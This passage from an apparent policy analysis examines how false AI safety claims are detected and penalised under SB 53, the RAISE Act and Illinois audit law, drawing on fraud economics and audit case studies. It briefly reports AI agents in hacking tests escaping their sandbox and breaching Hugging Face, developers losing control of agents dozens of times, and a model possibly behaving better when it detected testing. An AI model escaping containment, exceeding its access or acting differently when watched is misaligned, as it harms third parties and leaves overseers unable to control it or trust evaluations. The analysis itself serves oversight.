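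SB 53's incident reports did not reveal the attack either. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Most of the act's reporting categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the attack injured nobody. The state learned the details from OpenAI's publications and outside investigators.

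Both OpenAI and Governor Newsom responded to the gap. OpenAI wanted a stronger version of SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

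**The attorneys general's letter.** Officials elsewhere acted sooner and relied on other laws. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California and New York did not sign. The fifteen officials demanded that OpenAI:

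- preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier incidents and of any concerns about its safeguards;
- protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity from retaliation;
- stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run such tests safely.

The letter relies on "public reporting", including a Reuters article that drew on people familiar with OpenAI's practices. Some of what the attorneys general knew therefore came from insiders who had spoken to a journalist. The demand to preserve records covers internal logs and messages, which SB 53 does not require companies to keep.

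The attorneys general did not accuse OpenAI of lying about its test environment, and the company's August account suggests why that could be hard to prove. Suppose OpenAI had written in a June system card, "Our models cannot reach the internet during hacking tests." The sentence would have been false, but its writer might have relied in good faith on the company's validation of the sandbox. The state could argue that a reasonable company would have asked the team that had seen an agent online in May. If the court found that the writer had no reason to ask, the good-faith exception would protect OpenAI. Bonta's later lawsuit does accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, but no court has yet decided whether it did.

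An outside checker could have found the problem without having to show that anyone lied. Asking for every known case of a test agent reaching the internet might have turned up the May observation. A list of the activities OpenAI monitored would have shown that its software for monitoring models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

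An audit might also have missed this. The models exploited previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's own security staff repaired part of the system in early July without recognizing the wider danger. A yearly audit that finished in April would have come too early. The strongest argument for outside checking here is that someone who had access but was not responsible for the tests might have asked about warnings that OpenAI's leaders had not connected.

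### What voluntary reviews have found

Several developers have already let outsiders examine nonpublic evidence for their safety claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published the most detailed results. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and agreed that the risk was very low.

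METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided the unredacted text, along with a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR checked all five redactions and found that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding. This check is useful because readers otherwise have to take a company's word that what it removed was unimportant.

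METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it had two major objections. It thought the model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested, and it found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, since the company relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

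The review also uncovered an error in the published results. Anthropic had reported how well the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The error probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it is little evidence of deception. But it made METR slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

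METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a clearer example of an inaccurate safety claim. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Respondents judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold.

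Anthropic disclosed in its system card that five employees had first given other answers. It contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR judged the published statement "not accurate" and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also pointed out that the lowest-risk answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even sixteen such answers could not show that the risk was very low.

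METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original evidence alone. A reviewer of a model used only inside the company would have much less outside evidence.

A voluntary review can thus expose a false claim that no reader could have checked. This claim was probably not punishable, because Anthropic had a plausible reason for discounting the missing answer and METR did not think the error changed the main conclusion. The discovery also depended on Anthropic's honesty. METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so a company determined to hide the missing answer could have left it out.

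Anthropic could also have kept the public from learning of the error, because it could veto publication of the review. It did not use the veto and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not suppress a whole review. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes more generally that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

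A developer can also decline the next review. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

Outsiders have also begun to examine AI companies' internal use of their systems, which the public knows least about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate outside their developers' control. The assessment period ended on March 16, about two months before OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs of the July attack, and a company's systems can change a great deal in that time.

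After the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how its models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in total, and they accepted no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove nonpublic information from their report, but they could tell readers whether it had removed anything important without adequately describing it. They reported no such removal.

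The investigators concentrated on one week in July. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and they did not see the company's report before it came out. They could therefore say a good deal about what the models did, but they could not confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. A false-statement case would depend heavily on what the staff knew at the time.

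Members of Congress tried to learn more by writing letters. Representative Greg Casar noted that two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular, had found separate incidents involving OpenAI's models, and he asked for logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI had not released them and had referred him to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood investigation (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). That investigation had not tried to verify OpenAI's account. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) went further, writing that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit of the incident". An attorney general could use a subpoena to require OpenAI to hand over the logs, which a legislator cannot do by letter.

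### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Outside evaluators often depend on employees to explain a company's systems and find the right records. In early October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely employees can do this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang managed programs for the safety team.

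OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. The company said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

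The researchers dispute this:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

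In the letter, published on October 8, the three also denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared the company might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have found serious breaches that it cannot describe without revealing confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. But remaining employees cannot easily tell what the three did wrong, so even justified dismissals could make them more cautious about talking to an evaluator.

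SB 53 might not protect an employee who is fired for telling an outside evaluator, such as METR, about a false safety claim. Its whistleblower section protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Lawmakers could fix this by extending protection to employees who give information to an auditor or evaluator during an authorized review.

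### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

No one has measured what share of false safety claims goes undetected, but research on financial fraud provides a rough comparison. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the aftermath of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's 2002 collapse to estimate how much fraud large American companies conceal.

Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and they faced extra scrutiny because of the firm's role in the Enron scandal. This made frauds that had begun earlier more likely to surface. The economists could compare these companies with others that had kept their auditors and faced only ordinary scrutiny.

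Suppose 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies were equally honest before Andersen collapsed. Over the next few years, 30 frauds are discovered among the former Andersen clients and 10 among the others. The other companies probably had at least 30 frauds too, so ordinary scrutiny caught no more than a third of them. The share could be even lower, because the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients may have missed some frauds.

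These counts are invented, but the ratio matches the study's result. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, earlier research had put the true rate between 10% and 18%. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the study overstates how much fraud the other companies hid.

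The 10% figure is weak evidence about AI developers. The two state laws cover only a handful of companies, and a manager who inflates profits faces different temptations from one who exaggerates a safety test. The study also covers fraud, not honest mistakes like OpenAI's confidence in its sandbox.

The one-third figure is more informative, though it could be too high or too low. Public companies have yearly audits, a federal securities regulator and investors who lose money when executives lie. Frontier developers in California and New York have no equivalent outside check on their safety claims. A company that invents profits may also run out of cash, which exposes the fraud, while a false claim that a model cannot help design a pathogen may never be tested in a similar way. On the other hand, reporters, rivals and researchers watch the few leading AI companies unusually closely, and many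 employees care deeply about safety.

An earlier study by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing these frauds than investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Concern for reputation usually had little effect, except on journalists covering large cases.

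These results support SB 53's reliance on employees, but the act does not offer them a share of any penalty. The results are also a reason for caution about audits, because auditors had regular access to these companies and did not expose most of the frauds.

The chance that someone would discover a false safety claim probably varies widely. It may be higher than one in three for a claim about the safeguards on a popular public model, because thousands of people try to defeat them, and lower for a claim about internal use, where the evidence can consist of a few logs and the memories of a small team.

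## Are the penalties large enough to deter?

A false claim that is likely to be discovered may still be worth making if the penalty is small. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard analysis of this problem in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against what they would lose if caught. A rule therefore deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of a penalty times its total size exceeds the gain. Company C faced the same condition in the earlier example about safeguard scores. A fixed penalty deters a large company less than a small one, because the large company usually has more to gain.

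### What the maximum fines are worth

The full set of duties applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company just above that threshold takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty per violation, in about 17.5 hours, and $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeat violation, in about 2.2 days.

The best-known developers are much larger. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate it took in $1 million every 26 minutes. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, or $1 million every 79 seconds.

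Whether such a fine deters lying depends on how much the company gains by it. Suppose a developer releases a model two weeks early by falsely claiming to have finished its biological-weapon tests, and the model adds 1% to the company's revenue from the day of release. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that one in three corporate frauds comes to light, so suppose the chance of a penalty is also one in three.

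| Developer | Yearly revenue | Gain from releasing two weeks early | Total penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the revenue threshold | $500 million | $190,000 | $580,000 |
| OpenAI, at its 2025 rate | $20 billion | $7.7 million | $23 million |
| Alphabet, in 2025 | $400 billion | $153 million | $460 million |

California's maximum fine for one violation would be large enough to deter the smallest developer but far too small to deter the other two. Adding New York's penalties would not change this. If both states proved a false statement and a breach of the framework, and New York treated one of them as a repeat violation, the total would be at most $6 million. A company with a one-in-three chance of paying that would expect to lose $2 million, about a quarter of what OpenAI would gain in this example.

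The 1% figure is invented. Revenue overstates the gain because running a model costs money and some customers would have bought the model two weeks later anyway. But a company that releases before a rival may keep customers for years, which would make the lie worth more.

The one-in-three figure probably overstates the chance of a penalty, because it covers only discovery. The attorney general must then sue and win. If that happened in half of the discovered cases, the chance of a penalty would fall to one in six and every figure in the last column would double. The court must also set the fine according to the severity of the violation, so it might impose much less than the maximum for a lie that hurt nobody.

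New York's June 2025 bill had a higher maximum penalty of $30 million. A one-in-three chance of paying it would cost OpenAI $10 million on average, more than the $7.7 million gain in the example. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, including for giving misleading information in response to a Commission request. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

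### One lie or many

The most uncertain number in these calculations is how many violations a court would find. Suppose a developer publishes a false claim in a system card, repeats it in a blog post and an interview, and leaves the system card online for six months. California's maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court counted one violation, $3 million if it counted each statement, and about $180 million if it counted each day. Only the last of these would be enough to deter a company the size of OpenAI in the example above.

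Both acts forbid a developer to "make" a false statement, which gives some support to counting each statement, because a company makes a new one each time it repeats the claim. Counting each day is harder to justify. The RAISE Act's text, published by the New York State Senate, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for leaving false information in a developer's registration uncorrected, but no daily penalty for false safety claims. A court could infer that lawmakers did not want one. It could instead treat the six months as evidence of severity, which might justify a fine near the maximum but not above it.

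Courts may also resist penalties that grow without limit. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a $17,300 penalty against a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities, because the law required $100 for every day of the violation, with no cap and no discretion for the court. SB 53 gives courts discretion, so they would not necessarily reject daily penalties under it.

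Under consumer-protection law, the total penalty can depend heavily on how courts count violations. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under that law and a similar one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and more than 240,000 violations survived the appeal because the courts counted individual brochures and other marketing communications. A safety claim in a popular app could reach that many people, though one deep in a system card probably would not.

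### Costs beyond the fine

Defenders of the two laws can fairly object that nobody expects the fine alone to deter developers. The law firm Steptoe warns developers that they could also lose goodwill among AI users if they violate SB 53. A business customer that relied on a false claim might cancel its contract, and researchers who joined a company because of its safety promises might leave for a rival.

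Investors could impose much larger costs. OpenAI filed for a share listing in June 2026, and *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) valued the company at $1 trillion. At that value, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $10 billion. Federal securities law also lets investors sue over a material falsehood in share-offering documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. A developer that wanted to raise money from the public would therefore have a strong reason to check its safety claims first.

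Research on other industries suggests that the reputational cost of misconduct depends on who it harms. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that American companies that regulators had caught misreporting their finances lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as through legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that in pollution cases, companies' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, which left little sign of further damage to reputation.

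A likely reason is that misreporting hurts the company's own investors and customers, who then stop trusting it, while pollution mostly hurts other people. False claims about catastrophic risk are more like pollution, since most victims would not be customers. A business customer might still leave if the lie made it doubt the developer's other claims, such as those about how it protects customers' data.

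### Consumer-protection cases over safety claims

State consumer-protection laws already let attorneys general sue over false safety claims, and the RAISE Act leaves those laws in force. Florida filed the first such state suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, the suit brings ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The others allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

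The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that the product can lead teenagers to self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline. It also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements fail to disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Florida wants:

- up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade-practices law;
- damages, including triple and punitive damages;
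- a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
- an order against collecting data from children under 13 without notice to their parents and control by them.

Two features of the suit make it more threatening than a case under SB 53. Under Florida's law, a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, and the maximum penalty for 1,000 violations would be $10 million. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, whereas the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the developer. This matters because an executive who gains from an early release may not mind if shareholders pay the fine.

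OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the suit, according to Fortune (2026). Separately, state prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 university shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

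Other states have also investigated OpenAI. On June 12, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, Harvey reported. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). No ruling on Florida's claims had been reported by early December.

Florida's suit is good evidence that officials will use deception law against a leading AI developer, but weaker evidence that this approach would work for catastrophic risk. The state built much of its case from public material, including news reports, other people's lawsuits and studies in which researchers posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs and self-injury. Millions of people use ChatGPT, so some of the alleged harm is visible. If a developer falsely claimed that its model could not help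 design a pathogen, there would be no comparable group of injured users and perhaps no public evidence.

Alabama has used consumer law in a case closer to catastrophic risk. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced in August that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena relies on the state's deceptive-trade-practices law and makes 16 requests. One is for OpenAI to identify everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The answer could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but employees who want to stay anonymous may become less willing to raise concerns.

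### SB 53's enforcement record

No public enforcement action under SB 53 had appeared by early December 2026, eleven months after its main duties took effect. The Midas Project's two allegations against OpenAI had not led to a known case. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. It may therefore have unannounced inquiries.

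The lack of cases could mean that developers are complying, that they are breaking the law undetected, or that officials are still building a case. Whatever the reason, no company has yet seen a competitor pay a penalty, and companies probably judge their own risk partly by what happens to others. Some official evidence is due from January 2027. The attorney general must then begin reporting annually to the legislature and governor on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, in anonymized and combined form, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

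California Attorney General Bonta relied on older laws in his November suit over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Such a failure could also violate SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's published framework. Senator Wiener has told Pho that it was a mistake for SB 53 not to cover the attack.

The older laws also allow remedies beyond fines. Bonta is asking for an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

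The case also shows how slowly officials can learn what happened even after an attack becomes public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop had received no comment from OpenAI when it reported the filing. If the allegations are accurate, even subpoenas got the state much less information than an auditor would need.

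### When the harm would be catastrophic

Fines and lawsuits work best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to take care if the harm could exceed its assets or if it might never be sued. Catastrophic risk has both problems. A developer worth $5 billion that contributed to a pandemic costing $1 trillion could pay for at most 0.5% of the damage, and investigators might never establish which model had helped the person who made the pathogen.

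Supporters of the false-statement rule can reasonably reply that the attorney general can sue over a false system card on the day it appears, without showing that anyone was hurt. If the threat of a fine makes a company finish its biological-weapon tests before release, the rule may prevent the harm altogether.

The fine for a false safety claim has to reflect how dangerous the claim is. Suppose a lie leads customers and officials to accept a model with weak safeguards, which adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The lie then imposes an expected cost of $10 million on other people. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be only a tenth of that cost even if the state caught every liar, and about a thirtieth if it caught one in three.

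The speed of enforcement also matters. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. By the time the Midas Project filed its second complaint in September, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and no decision on the first complaint had been made public. A fine imposed after several newer models have replaced the one in question can still discourage future false claims, but it doesn't reduce the risk from models already in use.

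## Do audits paid for by the audited company find the truth?

A mandatory audit would avoid one weakness of the false-statement rule, because an auditor looks for false claims instead of waiting for someone to report them. But an auditor may not report everything they find. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses its auditor, pays them and decides whether to hire them again, so an auditor who exposes a false claim may lose a client. A large experiment with factories in India shows that this arrangement can make audits much less reliable, and that better incentives can help correct the problem.

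### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these factories hire a private firm that visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports the results to the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose their certificate.

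The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At the average fee, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

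The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in two industrial regions. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whatever the report said.
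3. Engineering colleges visited plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' closely. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had reported that only 7% exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings, so they were apparently making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

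Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

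The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Nearly all of the drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Plants changed their behaviour only where an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. Audits in Illinois may therefore do little to change developers' behaviour, because the penalty for a first violation there cannot exceed $1 million.

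The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not randomize the timing. Some false reporting also continued, with auditors under the new rules placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Duflo and colleagues add that two years may be too short to judge the reform, since the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

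### How Illinois compares

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Routine rechecks of the auditor's work | None | 20% of readings, unannounced | None |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year | None |
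| State certification of auditors | Every two years | Every two years | None |
| Limit on serving one client | Three years in a row | New assignments each year | None |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, then the public and the state, with redactions |

Illinois adopted none of the four changes in full. It bans tying an auditor's payment to the result, which removes the most direct incentive to cheat. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, which gives auditors the same reason to become known for leniency that auditors in Gujarat had. Illinois also lacks the certification and rotation rules of Gujarat's old system, which were not enough to keep auditors honest there.

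On the other hand, Illinois makes auditors' work much more visible, because developers must publish a redacted copy of each signed report. If a later incident reveals that a claim was false, anyone can look up which auditor passed it. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors commanded higher fees even in Gujarat. But they point out that concentration has not kept American auditing and credit ratings reliable without official oversight.

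Some of Gujarat's changes would need adjusting for frontier AI. An auditor may take months to learn how a developer's systems work, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that knowledge. The researchers suggest longer assignments in such settings. Gujarat's rechecks would be easier to copy. If an auditor reported that a developer had finished all twelve of its promised tests on time, a second team could pick three at random and ask for the original logs.

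Illinois lawmakers anticipated that officials might see some of an auditor's evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, exempted auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtained them, but it did not direct anyone to recheck the papers.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Auditors in Gujarat fabricated readings, but an auditor can also miss a serious problem while following the agreed procedure. In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years. Google had accepted a similar order. David Vladeck, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, said auditors would make sure both companies were meeting the commitments in their privacy policies.

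Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, according to the Daily Herald. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy, noted that PwC wrote this after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates that collection to between 2014 and 2016, so much of it fell within the period PwC assessed. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data, but the redacted report does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC.

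The design of the assessments made such a failure likely. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that Facebook and Google chose attestation, in which managers assert that their controls meet certain criteria and the assessor looks for supporting evidence. Google's assessment covered only seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. A security expert quoted in the paper compared a similar kind of certification to letting an athlete design the high-jump bar and then confirming that the athlete had cleared it.

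The evidence could also be limited. The professional standards PwC used required only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, so written policies often counted as evidence, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. A company could also change the standard between assessments, as Facebook did. Another expert in Gray's paper says that a weak assessment, for example, checks whether the company has a strict password policy, while a real audit tries to set up access with a weak password.

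This example raises a concern about Illinois's law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", because PwC also worked under professional standards. The Illinois law does not specify whether an auditor can accept a developer's written testing policy as evidence that the developer ran its tests, or must open the test logs.

AI developers have to publish their frameworks, so the public can at least see how strict a standard each has set for itself. Illinois auditors also have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, which would let a determined auditor look beyond the company's policies.

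The FTC later changed the rules for Facebook, announcing a $5 billion penalty and a new order in 2019. The order, which took effect in 2020, required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions, and it let the agency approve or remove the assessor (FTC, 2019). In 2023, the FTC reported that an assessor working under these rules had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) quotes the agency's allegation that the gaps posed "substantial risks to the public", but notes that the published document hides what they were.

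These findings were preliminary, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, could contest them. The comparison also involves one company at two times, so something other than the new rules might explain the change. Still, it suggests that an assessor who works for a company can report bad news if the assessor must test the company's claims firsthand and can be dismissed by a regulator.

### New York City's hiring audits

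An audit law can also fail because companies don't publish audits or officials don't read them carefully. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is 80% of the men's. Employers must report this ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

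For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice the law requires for job applicants. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs qualify. So when an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it ignored the law or was exempt.

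*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The researchers knew of no public collection kept by the city. Some employers or auditors had overwritten an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly.

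Missing data made the published results harder to trust. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also considered 50 applicants who did not give their sex, and advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 150 women, and the ratio drops from 80% to 67%. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could have ratios below 80%, a common warning sign of discrimination.

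New York City officials rarely noticed problems in the audits they reviewed under the city's AI hiring law. The state comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency found one case of noncompliance in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The city also relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

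Illinois should notice a missing audit more easily, because its law covers only a handful of companies, which must send their reports to the state. Judging those reports will be harder, and if city officials missed most of the apparent problems in tables of hiring rates, state lawyers may struggle to spot a poor audit of tests for biological-weapon risks.

### How much a clean report is worth

A clean audit report should reassure the public only to the extent that the auditor would have caught a false claim. Suppose developers make 1,000 safety claims, 100 of them false, and auditors never reject a true one.

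| Auditor | Claims passed | False claims among them | Chance that a passed claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Catches 10% of false claims | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
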